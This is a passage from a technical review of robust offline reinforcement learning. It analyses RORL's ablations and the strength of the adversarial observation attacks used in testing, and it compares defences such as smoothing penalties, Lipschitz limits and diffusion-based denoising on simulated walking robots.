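
If RORL without the OOD loss had kept 76% of its random-noise score, as the full version does, it would have averaged 51.8 instead of 45.2. Of the 26 points it lost, about 19 therefore reflect worse walking and about 7 reflect lost robustness. Restricting the OOD loss to unperturbed states lowers the average by 18.8 points, about 15 from worse walking and 4 from lost robustness.

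Policy smoothing shows the opposite pattern. Removing it lowers the score by only 5.9 points, but about 5 of those come from lost robustness. By this measure, policy smoothing contributes nearly as much to robustness as the OOD loss, which mainly improves the agent's walking. The split assumes that a weaker agent loses the same proportion of its score to an attack, which may not hold exactly. The split may also hide failed runs, since one collapsed run in four would produce a score of roughly 68.4.

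Removing value smoothing lowers the score by 2.5 points, a difference too small to interpret with four seeds. The published scores may also come from code with an uncorrected value-smoothing loss, because Yang and colleagues fixed that loss in their public code a month after they last revised the paper in October 2022.

RORL without the OOD loss is SAC-10 with the two smoothing penalties, so comparing the bottom two rows of the table isolates the effect of smoothing. On average, the share of the score kept under attack is almost the same, 66% against 65%. But smoothing raised the share kept under the zeroth-order action-difference attack from 77% to 91%, and lowered it under the min-Q attack from 61% to 52%. Smoothing may make the policy steadier without protecting it where errors are damaging, or smoother Q-functions may guide the min-Q attacker better.

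The comparison is cleaner on halfcheetah, because SAC-10 works there and RORL uses no OOD loss there. Smoothing lowered the score by 1.5 points under random noise and raised it by 2.5 to 3.9 points under the four deliberate attacks. This is a modest benefit, if it holds up over more seeds.

RORL did about equally well on walker2d-medium with 6, 8 or 10 Q-functions at small radii, but the version with 10 did considerably better at larger radii.

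### How fair the comparison is

SAC-10 is a poor baseline for judging robustness on two of the three robots. On hopper-medium it scores only 0.8 with accurate readings, so its robust score of 0.95 is uninformative. Its score even rises slightly under the strongest attack. On walker2d-medium its clean score is 46.7 with a standard deviation of 45.3, which is consistent with two runs reaching about 92 and two failing. If Yang and colleagues attacked those same four agents, the two working ones would have averaged about 61 under attack, close to EDAC's 59.7. SAC-10's low robust score on this task would then mostly reflect unreliable training.

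The comparison with EDAC is more informative, because EDAC with ten networks scored 64.1, 87.6 and 103.6 on the three medium datasets when the state readings were accurate. An and colleagues also used ten networks on halfcheetah and walker2d, but they used 50 on hopper. The smaller hopper ensemble did not lower EDAC's score with accurate readings, but it may have made EDAC less robust to the attacks, since RORL's robustness grew with ensemble size.

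Yang and colleagues did not attack full-size SAC-N, although it scores well on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium when observations are unperturbed (100.3 and 87.9). Attacking it would show whether a large ensemble provides some of RORL's robustness without smoothing.

Tuning also favours RORL. Yang and colleagues chose its smoothing radii and several other settings separately for each of the three datasets, while EDAC kept η = 1 throughout and SAC-10 has no setting aimed at robustness. Tuning such settings is legitimate for a method built for robustness, but if the choice depended on results under the same five attacks, RORL's scores include some luck from picking the best of several attempts. The robust scores also lack standard deviations, so the small differences on halfcheetah are hard to judge.

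Yang and colleagues also tested whether a single RORL agent can achieve both high clean scores and robustness. They took the agents from the clean tests, which were trained with radii of at most 0.01, and attacked them on six datasets at radii up to 0.05. RORL kept the highest performance within some range of radii, while ten-network EDAC and SAC-10 declined faster on most tasks and attacks. A single RORL agent can therefore combine high clean scores with some robustness to small errors, though not at the radii used for the main robustness results.

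### Tests by other researchers

The most useful outside test of RORL is in *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024), which proposes a rival defence and is by a different Yang. Yang and Xu trained RORL themselves and compared it with four other offline methods, but not with EDAC or SAC-N. The four are CQL; BCQ, from the paper that named extrapolation error; TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3; and Diffusion QL, which uses a diffusion model to keep its policy near the data. The public code for *DMBP* includes all five methods and the attack scripts.

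Yang and Xu mostly reproduced RORL's clean scores. On the medium-replay datasets for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, they got 66.7, 103.1 and 88.7, compared with 61.9, 102.8 and 90.4 in the original paper. On the expert datasets they got 108.5, 110.4 and 104.8, compared with 105.2, 112.8 and 115.4. Only the expert walker2d score is clearly lower, and its standard deviation is 12.5.

They then perturbed the readings in three ways: uniform noise, an action-difference attack and a min-Q attack, each attack keeping the best of 20 random samples. These averages cover the three perturbations on the expert and medium-replay data:

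| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 24.0 | 72.1 | 83.8 |
| CQL | 28.0 | 49.7 | 70.9 |
| Diffusion QL | 20.3 | 42.0 | 60.6 |
| TD3+BC | 23.3 | 25.6 | 49.9 |
| BCQ | 13.3 | 25.6 | 47.3 |

RORL has the best average on hopper and walker2d, and the best score in nine of the 18 tests. Its most striking result is on walker2d-medium-replay, where it scored 81.9 under the action-difference attack and no other method scored above 19.7. But CQL did better than RORL on the walker2d expert data under all three perturbations.

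RORL did badly on halfcheetah. On medium-replay, it started about 20 points ahead of CQL and ended behind it under all three perturbations, although it stayed ahead in a separate test with Gaussian noise. On the expert data, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut RORL's score from 108.5 to 15.4 and CQL's from 93.0 to 18.1. This looks very different from the original tests, where random noise did little damage on halfcheetah.

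The two sets of radii are not comparable, because Yang and Xu added their noise to the raw readings. An error of 0.05 can be large for a joint angle that varies little and trivial for a fast-changing velocity. The hyperparameters probably matter too. Yang and Xu used the recommended values for each dataset, and for expert and medium-replay data the RORL paper lists only the values for clean tests. On halfcheetah, those are smoothing radii of 0.001 or 0.005 and no OOD loss, so the agent hardly differs from SAC-10. The walker2d agents had the OOD loss, and their policy penalties were ten times as strong.

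If that is what happened, the poor halfcheetah results are not a fair test of RORL tuned for attacks. They still show how RORL performs with the published clean settings, and that the benefit does not automatically carry over from one robot to another.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) tested RORL against a different kind of sensor error. In each episode, an unknown constant offset shifts the agent's observed position in a maze. The offset comes from real time-series data rather than an attacker. In a large maze, RORL averaged 2.8 over five sources of offsets, while TD3+BC averaged 3.0 and Diffusion QL 3.5. Smoothing did not help here, which makes sense, since it encourages similar actions at nearby positions, and an agent whose observed position is in the wrong corridor needs a different action.

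After Ada and colleagues estimated the offset and corrected the readings, the same RORL agents averaged 71.9, compared with 34.4 for TD3+BC and 38.8 for Diffusion QL. The correction leaves smaller errors, of the kind that smoothing should handle. RORL may also be better at this maze, so determining how much of the gap comes from robustness would require the scores with accurate readings.

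## Whether the attacks used in the tests were strong enough

Experimenters can't compute the worst attacker for a walking robot, so they report the score under some weaker one. Writing J(π, ν) for the score of policy π under attacker ν,

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;J(\pi,\nu_{\text{tested}})$$

The measured score is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case score. RORL's robust score on walker2d was 43.3 under the strongest attack tested, so its worst-case score is at most 43.3, give or take sampling error, and could be far lower.

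Comparisons between agents have the same problem. If two walkers score 43 and 36 under the same attack, their worst-case scores could be 10 and 30, which would reverse their ranking. The ranking is reliable only if the attack comes about equally close to the worst case for both agents.

In the RORL tests, a better search made the attack much more harmful. When Yang and colleagues added gradient steps to the min-Q attack, with the same objective and the same Q-functions, RORL's robust score on walker2d fell from 71.0 to 43.3 and EDAC's from 62.1 to 35.9. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a longer search would do more harm to their most robust Atari agents by raising the number of gradient steps from 10 to 50, but the rewards fell no further. Yang and colleagues report no such check, but the rough linear model used earlier suggests that their search was fairly good. In that model, if each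 of the 10 steps moves every reading by ε/10 in its harmful direction, the best of 20 random starts does about 90% of the maximum harm. The attack's objective is more likely to be the weakness than its search.

### A critic trained for the attacker

The min-Q attack normally uses the Q-function, or critic, that the agent learned during training. That critic may guide the attack poorly, and some agents, including those trained with PPO (a standard online algorithm), don't learn a Q-function.

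The robust Sarsa attack of Zhang and colleagues trains a fresh critic for the finished policy:

1. Run the policy without an attack and record transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action the policy actually took next. (The initials of "state, action, reward, state, action" give Sarsa its name.)
2. Fit a Q-function to these transitions, with a penalty for changing sharply between similar actions.
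3. Use gradient steps to find the reading ŝ that minimises Q(*s*, π(ŝ)), as in the ordinary min-Q attack.

The loss in the second step is

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

where B(*a*) is a small box around the action, for example 0.05 in each direction on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty resembles value smoothing, but it applies to actions instead of states. This is the kind of smoothness an attacker needs, because the attack holds the true state fixed and changes only the action.

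Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary PPO agent with SA-PPO, which adds a policy-smoothing penalty much like RORL's. These are raw returns on Walker2d at a perturbation radius of 0.05, averaged over 50 episodes. The last column shows returns under an attack that combines robust Sarsa with the action-difference attack.

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Combined |
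|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| SA-PPO | 4,912 | 4,895 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |

The action-difference attack is too weak to show that PPO needs a defence or that smoothing helps, because walkers trained with PPO and with SA-PPO, the smoothed version, both keep 97% of their return under it. Smoothing clearly helps against Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack, under which the PPO walker keeps 20% of its return and the SA-PPO walker keeps 53%.

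The gap between the attacks isn't always so wide. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 readings, the action-difference attack alone cut PPO's score from 5,271 to 1,140, and robust Sarsa lowered it only slightly more, to 1,036. But nobody can tell in advance which agents a simple attack will miss.

Robust Sarsa also has a weakness, because its critic learns from the actions the policy takes without an attack and has to extrapolate to the actions an attack provokes. An offline agent's critic has the same difficulty with actions missing from its dataset.

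### Adversaries that plan over an episode

Robust Sarsa uses a better critic, but like the min-Q and action-difference attacks, it plans only one step ahead. None of the three can plan a fall that takes 50 steps to develop.

The method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a shift for each reading, clipped to the permitted range. PPO trains it to minimise the frozen victim's total reward over an episode. This applies the theory of the worst attacker for a fixed policy, but the network only approximates that attacker.

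| Robot | Agent | No attack | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |

On halfcheetah, a return of −660 means that the adversary made the robot run backwards. The Robust Sarsa attack had only brought it close to a standstill. SA-PPO resists the attacks on this robot, but its return without an attack is about half of PPO's, a large loss in exchange for smoothness.

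The PPO walker here is a different agent from the one in the 2020 table. The action-difference attack cut its return by over a third, but had barely affected the earlier agent. On the smoothed walker, robust Sarsa did less damage than action difference. Because the attacks rank differently from agent to agent, Zhang and colleagues attacked every agent in their main comparison with all six kinds, in many configurations, and reported the lowest return. This meant hundreds of adversaries for a single agent.

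Even a learned adversary can miss a weakness. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tested a smoothed PPO walker that returned 4,323 without an attack, 4,097 under the robust Sarsa attack, and 4,101 against an adversary trained with PPO. Six of the eight attacks in the test would have made the walker look nearly invulnerable. But the same kind of adversary trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) cut the return to 293, and a variant that first picks a harmful direction for the action cut it to 281.

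The last two attacks also removed smoothing's advantage. Under the robust Sarsa attack, the smoothed walker's return was almost twice that of ordinary PPO (4,097 against 2,140), but its lowest return over all the attacks was 281, against 540 for ordinary PPO. These two lowest returns vary so much between episodes that the difference means little, but they don't show a benefit from smoothing.

### What RORL faced

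Yang and colleagues used neither robust Sarsa nor a learned adversary. Their deliberate attacks all work one step at a time, and the two min-Q attacks depend on the victim's own Q-functions. The outside tests by Yang and Xu were weaker still, because their attacks kept the best of only 20 random readings.

Averaging over attacks also makes the scores look better, because the average includes random noise and two attacks that use the weaker search. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the relevant figure for RORL on walker2d is its lowest score, 43.3, not its average of 71.2.

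Stronger tests would need only existing tools. A tester can use RORL's public code and D4RL's simulators to run the finished policies for as many episodes as an attack requires, because the limits of offline training apply only while the agent is learning.

### Attacking each agent with the other's Q-functions

Yang and colleagues ran one experiment on the quality of the attacker's information. In the standard min-Q tests, the attacker used RORL's Q-functions against RORL and EDAC's against EDAC. They then swapped the Q-functions so they could compare the two agents under attacks guided by the same ones. On walker2d-medium, at the largest min-Q attack, RORL's lead over EDAC grew from 37.3 points to 51.2.

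With the same policies and radius, the choice of critic therefore changed the result by 13.9 points. The Q-functions that RORL learned were evidently a better guide to attacking EDAC than EDAC's own, although one would expect them to be worse because they are estimates for RORL's policy, not EDAC's.

A rough Q-function can make an agent appear robust by misleading the attacker. Suppose a walker's correct torque is 0.3, which has a true value of 400, and the permitted false readings can move the torque anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. A torque of 0.5 would trip the walker and has a true value of 300. A torque of 0.25 has a true value of 398, but the Q-function has a narrow, spurious dip there and estimates 250. The min-Q attacker looks for the lowest estimate, so it chooses the reading that produces 0.25. The walker loses 2 points instead of 100 and appears robust in the test, but an attacker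 with a more accurate critic would still trip it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that EDAC's value function may not be smooth and that RORL's is. This may be part of the explanation, but RORL's value smoothing compares different states for the same action, whereas the attacker compares different actions at the same state. EDAC's diversity term is another possible explanation, because it shortens the average gradient of the ten Q-functions, which the attacker follows. If all ten gradients have the same length and their similarities average zero, the average gradient is 1/√10, or about 32%, as long as it would be if they all pointed the same way, which gives the attacker a much weaker signal. Attacking EDAC through just one of its Q-functions, or with a robust Sarsa critic, would test this explanation.

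Pessimistic value estimates can also mislead an attacker, because a search for low-value actions may find one that is unfamiliar rather than harmful. This could affect attacks on RORL too.

The exchange suggests that EDAC's critic may have misdirected the min-Q attacker, which would be another reason why RORL's lead on walker2d was smaller under the min-Q attacks than under the action-difference attacks.

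Results from agents trained online with SAC, the algorithm RORL builds on, support the same conclusion. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* compared plain SAC with Robust-SAC, which adds policy smoothing. "Lowest" is the lowest return under any of the attacks, which include robust Sarsa and four learned adversaries.

| Robot | SAC, no attack | SAC, min-Q | SAC, lowest | Robust-SAC, no attack | Robust-SAC, min-Q | Robust-SAC, lowest |
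|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 10,985 | 3,424 | −51 | 6,350 | 2,601 | 2,026 |
| Hopper | 3,199 | 3,281 | 2,979 | 3,237 | 2,947 | 2,947 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 3,550 | 337 | 5,840 | 5,180 | 5,180 |

Against the smoothed agents, min-Q was the most damaging attack on hopper and walker2d and fairly close to the most damaging on halfcheetah. Against plain SAC, it missed most of the remaining damage on two of the three robots. If offline agents behave similarly, stronger attacks would lower EDAC's scores more than RORL's, so RORL's lead could grow even as its own score fell. But this prediction is a guess based on online agents at radii of 0.15 or less, and the smoothed PPO walker shows that a good adversary can also wipe out a lead.

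### Training against a worst-case adversary

The same 2025 paper proposes a defence, VALT (virtual alternative training). Training on attacked readings, the obvious defence, can fail badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO walker during half its training steps, its final return was −11 even without an attack. Alternately training the agent and a learned adversary works better, but the adversary needs its own episodes, which roughly doubles the experience required.

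VALT avoids the second learning process by computing the adversary's choice from the agent's own Q-function. This works if the Q-function already accounts for future attacks, because the adversary's value for reporting ŝ in state *s* is then the agent's expected value of acting on ŝ, with the sign reversed. One version mixes the worst reading found by gradient search with random ones. The other trains a small network to select harmful readings more often, though not always the worst one.

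On halfcheetah, the lowest return over all attacks was 4,647 for the first version of VALT and 2,026 for Robust-SAC. On hopper, the figures were 3,212 and 2,947. On walker2d, simple smoothing did better, with 5,180 against 4,981 for the better version of VALT. Training took 1.5 million steps on walker2d, while the alternating PPO method took 10 million.

The paper explicitly leaves offline learning out of scope. VALT learns from stored transitions, but its training targets evaluate actions that the policy would take after false readings, and many of those would be untried at the recorded state. An offline version would need some form of pessimism about the untried actions.

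### Perturbations that leave the box

All the attacks so far keep each reading within ε of its true value. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents that see images, this limit makes defences look better than they are. Small changes to every pixel rarely alter what an image shows, such as a pedestrian in the road, and a good denoiser can recover the original.

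The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model learns to generate the next frame of a game or driving simulation from earlier frames and actions. During the attack, the victim's Q-function steers the generation towards frames that cause bad actions, and a second network keeps the frames realistic. One version works from the true history and might delete a pedestrian at a crossing. The other continues a false history, so that the car appears to have already passed the crossing.

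In the Atari game Freeway, an unattacked agent scored 34.1. An agent with a diffusion-based defence called DP-DQN scored 29.0 under a gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 15/255. SHIFT cut this score to 21.8 with the true history and 10.6 with the false one. It also cut the score of an agent protected by DMBP, Yang and Xu's defence for offline policies, to 22.0 with the true history and 19.2 with the false one. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, no defence scored better than −14.0 when SHIFT attacked every frame.

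These tests attacked variants of DQN, an online algorithm, so they included an offline defence but not an offline-trained policy. The results don't translate directly to Walker2d, whose state is 17 numbers, but a similar attack could conceivably give the policy a realistic state from a different part of the stride. That state would usually lie far outside the small box in which RORL smooths the policy. Extending the smoothing that far wouldn't help, because the policy has to act differently at different points in the stride to walk.

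### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A low score under attack can also mean that the task has become impossible. If an attacker hides a robot's position just as it crosses a narrow bridge, no policy may be able to cross safely. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the attack by what it leaves achievable. In each state, for each action, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve

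$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Q_clean is the highest value any policy can achieve without an attack, and Q_worst is the highest value any policy can achieve under the worst permitted attack. If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 0 and α is 0.3, the attack must still allow a policy to achieve a value of at least 30. The attack can therefore be strong on open ground but must be weak on the bridge.

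Schott and colleagues train against these attacks, using a learned critic to estimate the return at each attack size and choosing the size accordingly. With intermediate values of α, this gave policies that were robust over a wider range of attack sizes than training at a fixed or random radius, without reducing performance when there was no attack. In a small grid world with α = 0.3, the agent reached its goal, whereas standard worst-case planning was so cautious that it avoided the path. The value of α also determines how much caution is worthwhile. At 0.3, a safer route that scores 10 points lower in normal conditions becomes preferable if it scores more than about 4.3 points higher in the worst case (0.3/0.7 of the 10 points), provided the attack does nearly all the damage it is allowed to do.

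The critic learns from episodes under attack, which a tester with a simulator can collect but an offline agent can't. The same idea would help in judging RORL, because it is hard to say how much of the drop in its score at a radius of 0.3 is due to RORL itself without knowing what the best possible policy would score there.

### Certified lower bounds

An attack gives an upper limit on the worst-case score, and a certificate gives a lower limit. The true value lies between them, and the gap can be wide. One of the smoothed Atari agents trained by Zhang and colleagues kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under attack. It may have been perfectly safe, but their program could not certify any of its actions.

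The 2026 work on certified lower bounds for risk-sensitive agents relies on adding noise to each observation. A rough calculation shows why this is difficult over a long walk. Shifting each of 17 readings by ε moves the observation a distance of ε√17, and over 1,000 steps the combined distance is ε√17,000, or about 130ε. Suppose the noisy agent reaches a target return with probability 0.99 when nobody attacks, which corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations. To guarantee that it reaches that return half the time under attack, the simplest argument of this kind requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 130ε/2.33, or about 56ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.56, over half the normal spread of each reading. For 0.3, the largest radius in the RORL tests, it is about 17, which would make the readings useless.

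A certificate of this type applies to a trained policy regardless of how it was trained, so it could cover an offline agent at very small perturbation radii. Yang and colleagues give no certificate for RORL. They cite a method that certifies offline policies against poisoned training data, which is a different threat from state perturbations.

### Who could carry out such an attack

One reply is that this matters little in practice, because almost nobody faces such an attacker. To run the min-Q attack on a real walker, someone would have to know its true state, have copies of its policy and Q-functions, and rewrite all 17 readings every 0.008 seconds. A person with that much access might find it easier to rewrite the motor commands. Yang and colleagues call access to the Q-functions a strong assumption for many real settings.

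Learned adversaries weaken this reply a little, because they don't need the victim's weights or Q-functions. They do need the true state, the reward and a great many episodes. One online method that trains a SAC walker against a PPO adversary used five million more steps than plain SAC, presumably for the adversary. That is about 11 hours of continuous walking, which is trivial to run in a simulator but quite hard to arrange on a robot the attacker doesn't own.

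If sensor noise is the realistic threat, the random-noise test is the relevant one, and its results are valid even without a clever attacker. But RORL loses most of its advantage if only that test counts, because on walker2d and halfcheetah the advantage appears only under deliberate attacks, which may have been too weak.

Uniform noise isn't a very good model of a faulty sensor either. The test draws a new error at every step, so the errors partly cancel over a stride, whereas a badly calibrated joint sensor is off by the same amount in the same direction at every step. A tester could search the allowed perturbations for the constant offset that does the most damage over a whole episode. This would need only a simulator and the trained policy, and a worn sensor could produce the same error without an attacker.

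## Other defences for offline policies

RORL is one of several ways to protect an offline policy from wrong readings. Some methods add smoothing penalties to simpler agents, or limit how steeply a network's output can change with its input. Others leave the policy unchanged and correct the reading before the policy receives it. A few address a related problem, where a robot really is in an unfamiliar state, and train the policy to return to familiar ones.

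### Smoothing without an ensemble penalty

Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, added smoothing to TD3+BC, which stays close to the data by imitation and has no penalty for uncertainty. During training they attack each recorded state with five gradient steps inside a box of radius 0.05, then add one of two penalties:

$$\text{actor defence: }\big(\pi(\hat{s})-\pi(s)\big)^2\qquad\qquad \text{critic defence: }\big(Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

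These are close relatives of SR²L's penalties. Neither lowers the values of perturbed states, as RORL's OOD loss does.

The tests are stronger than RORL's in one respect, because they include robust Sarsa. The attacker gets 10,000 transitions from the test environment and trains its own critic on them. These are scores on walker2d for agents without any defence, combined over expert, medium-expert and medium-replay data:

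| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Min-Q | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

CQL scores 36.7 when its own Q-function guides the attacker and 13.8 when a fresh critic does. The exchange of Q-functions between RORL and EDAC suggested the same weakness, which appears here in an offline agent under a standard attack. For TD3+BC, the attack was slightly stronger with the agent's own critic, so a careful tester would run both attacks.

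The defences helped only a little. Across all three robots, TD3+BC scored 0.87 without an attack (where 1 is expert performance) and averaged 0.53 in the defence comparison. The critic defence raised the average to 0.55 and the actor defence to 0.57. The paper reports these as gains of 10% and 11%, but its rounded scores imply about 4% and 8%.

The medium-replay results are less encouraging. The actor defence raised the average score across the robots by about two points under random noise and under the action-difference attack. It lowered the average from 21.0 to 18.9 under min-Q and by about half a point under robust Sarsa. RORL showed a similar pattern compared with EDAC on walker2d. On halfcheetah's medium-expert data, the actor defence lowered the score from 91.9 to 66.9 when there was no attack.

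On walker2d-medium-expert, the actor defence raised the min-Q score from 43.9 to 70.3, but the undefended agents varied so much between seeds that a failed run may explain part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues tried five penalty weights and reported the best result. Training took 4.55 hours with the actor defence and 5.56 with the critic defence, compared with 3.05 for plain TD3+BC.

RO2O, from *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, keeps much more of RORL. It combines the ordinary training error, a smoothness loss and a penalty on OOD actions, and it continues to use the ensemble and the smoothing during online fine-tuning. Online experience would help with the ledge problem described earlier, but the robot would have to slip to gain that experience. A good fine-tuning score would not show that the agent copes with false readings.

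### A slope limit built into the policy

A different approach limits the network itself. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, train a policy to copy an expert and give each layer an adjustable bound on how much it can stretch its input. Each layer uses the weights

$$\hat{W}_i=W_i\,\frac{\text{softplus}(c_i)}{\|W_i\|_\infty}$$

where ‖W‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and softplus keeps the bound positive. The product of the layers' bounds limits the slope of the whole network. A penalty applies only while that product exceeds a chosen constant L, so the network keeps whatever flexibility L allows.

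A defence that imitates the behaviour in the dataset has no Q-function, so it avoids the main danger of smoothing offline, which is overestimating values. But the policy can only be about as good as the behaviour it copies.

Each dataset held 100 episodes from expert agents trained online. The table gives raw returns at a radius of 0.03. A trained adversary generates the action-difference attack here.

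| Robot | Policy | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Action difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | plain cloning | 3,340 | 1,949 | 889 |
| | slope limit, L = 50 | 3,330 | 2,379 | 1,094 |
| | SR²L penalty | 3,182 | 2,087 | 873 |
| Walker2d | plain cloning | 4,378 | 4,377 | 1,394 |
| | slope limit, L = 30 | 4,370 | 4,388 | 2,268 |
| | SR²L penalty | 4,418 | 4,405 | 1,379 |
| Humanoid | plain cloning | 5,399 | 5,334 | 2,348 |
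| | slope limit, L = 5 | 5,313 | 5,302 | 3,548 |
| | SR²L penalty | 5,449 | 5,398 | 2,430 |

The slope limit barely reduced performance without an attack and clearly helped under attack on walker2d and humanoid. The SR²L penalty did no better than plain cloning, though it may have needed different settings. The Robust Sarsa attack barely reduced the walkers' performance, although it had greatly reduced that of the PPO walkers of Zhang and colleagues.

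Wu and colleagues also derive a certificate. For a deterministic policy, the value lost to the worst attacker is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}L_P\right)L\,\epsilon$$

Here L_r and L_P limit how quickly the rewards and next-state probabilities change with the state and action. Unlike the earlier bound, this one is meant to stay informative when a policy has no noise.

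The same problem affects L_P, which compares next-state probabilities by total variation distance. These simulators are deterministic, so any change in the next state gives a distance of 1, however small the change in torque, and no finite L_P exists. Even if we set L_P to 1 and ignore L_r, the walker's L of 30 and a radius of 0.03 give a bound of about 8,900 R_max. The largest possible loss is 100 R_max, so the experiments are better evidence for this method than its certificate.

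The method also requires choosing L. With a large value, the network behaves like an ordinary one, while a small value makes the policy too sluggish to walk well. However, the method is simpler than RORL because training doesn't involve searching for harmful perturbations.

### Why penalties often smooth too little

In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) examined why L2C2, Kobayashi's earlier penalty, had so little effect and found three faults in the implementation.

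L2C2 samples random points around a state and is meant to weight the nearest ones up to 100 times as heavily as the furthest. But it measures distance by the largest change in any one reading, which averages 94% of the maximum when there are 17 readings, so a typical sample gets a weight only about 6% above the minimum. The penalty also measured changes in the policy with the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. This distance is almost flat once two action distributions barely overlap, so training gets almost no signal where the policy changes most. Replacing it with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, fixes this.

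The remaining fault is averaging over the batch, and RORL has it too. RORL keeps the worst perturbation around each state, but then averages over 256 states, so one abrupt switch counts for little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka replace the average of the penalties ℓ_i with

$$T\,\ln\sum_i \exp(\ell_i/T)$$

and set T to the batch's mean penalty. If three states have penalties of 1, 1 and 10, the mean is 4, and the worst state gets 83% of the weight in the gradient instead of a third.

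In tests on three simulated tasks with two online algorithms, 20 seeds each, and slight sensor noise, the new version gave smoother control in every case and better returns in all but one. On a real four-legged robot, the smoothed policy followed sudden sideways commands that made the ordinary policy fall. In a task that rewards speed, though, stronger smoothing slowed the robot down. None of the agents learned from a fixed dataset.

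Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, do work offline. They argue that penalties such as L2C2 are risky there because they evaluate the policy at invented states. Their alternative uses only recorded transitions and trains the policy's slope to match how the recorded actions changed:

$$\|\pi(s)-a\|^2+\big\|\nabla_s\pi(s)\,(s'-s)-(a'-a)\big\|^2$$

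Unlike a smoothing penalty, which pushes the change in action towards zero, this loss pushes it towards the change found in the data. The policy can therefore still switch sharply between two recorded states when it has to.

On nine D4RL datasets cut to 10,000 transitions, TD3+BC averaged 14.7. Adding L2C2 raised this to 27.8, CAPS (a similar penalty) to 26.3, and the new loss to 45.8. LipsNet, a network with a built-in slope limit, stayed at 14.7. These results only partly support the argument about invented states, since L2C2 improved the score on all nine datasets and CAPS on eight. The main weakness of the two penalties was that they helped too little. On walker2d-expert, for example, L2C2 reached 7.4 and CAPS 3.9, against 82.3 for the new loss.

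These scores were obtained with accurate readings. Cheng and colleagues' loss constrains the policy's response only in the direction the robot moved, but a false reading can shift the state in any of 17 directions. Measuring how much protection the loss gives would require attacking the policy.

### Repairing the reading first

All the methods so far choose an action from a single sensor reading, which isn't enough to tell whether a lean is real. The previous readings help a great deal. Suppose the walker's sensor reports a lean of 0.05 radians. The torso would have to rotate at more than 6 radians per second to lean that far in one 0.008-second step, so if it was upright and still at the previous step, the sensor is probably wrong.

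Yang and Xu's DMBP uses history in this way. It is a diffusion model trained on recorded states with noise added. At each step of a walk it works as follows:

1. It takes the new reading, the last action, and its own estimates of the preceding states.
2. A network predicts the noise in the reading, and the program removes part of it. This repeats for a set number of rounds.
3. The program does the whole calculation 50 times in parallel, with different random numbers, and averages the results.
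4. The policy acts on the repaired state, which also joins the history for the next step.

In training, a noisy state x is a mixture of the true state and a Gaussian noise vector n, so an estimate of the noise gives an estimate of the state:

$$x=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,s+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,n\quad\Rightarrow\quad s\approx\frac{x-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\hat{n}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}$$

The number ᾱ is close to 1 for light noise and falls as the noise grows.

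Step 4 lets an error in one estimate feed into the next, so Yang and Xu train the network over several consecutive steps, using its own earlier estimates as input. On hopper-expert, a version trained on single steps accumulated severe errors. Training over six steps fixed most of this, and longer sequences gave almost no further improvement.

One advantage is that the policy needs no retraining. Yang and Xu used the same denoiser with all five base policies, including RORL. Each pair below gives the score on the expert and medium-replay data without and with DMBP, averaged over uniform noise and the two deliberate attacks.

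| Policy | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 24.0 → 63.1 | 72.1 → 84.1 | 83.8 → 89.9 | 60.0 → 79.0 |
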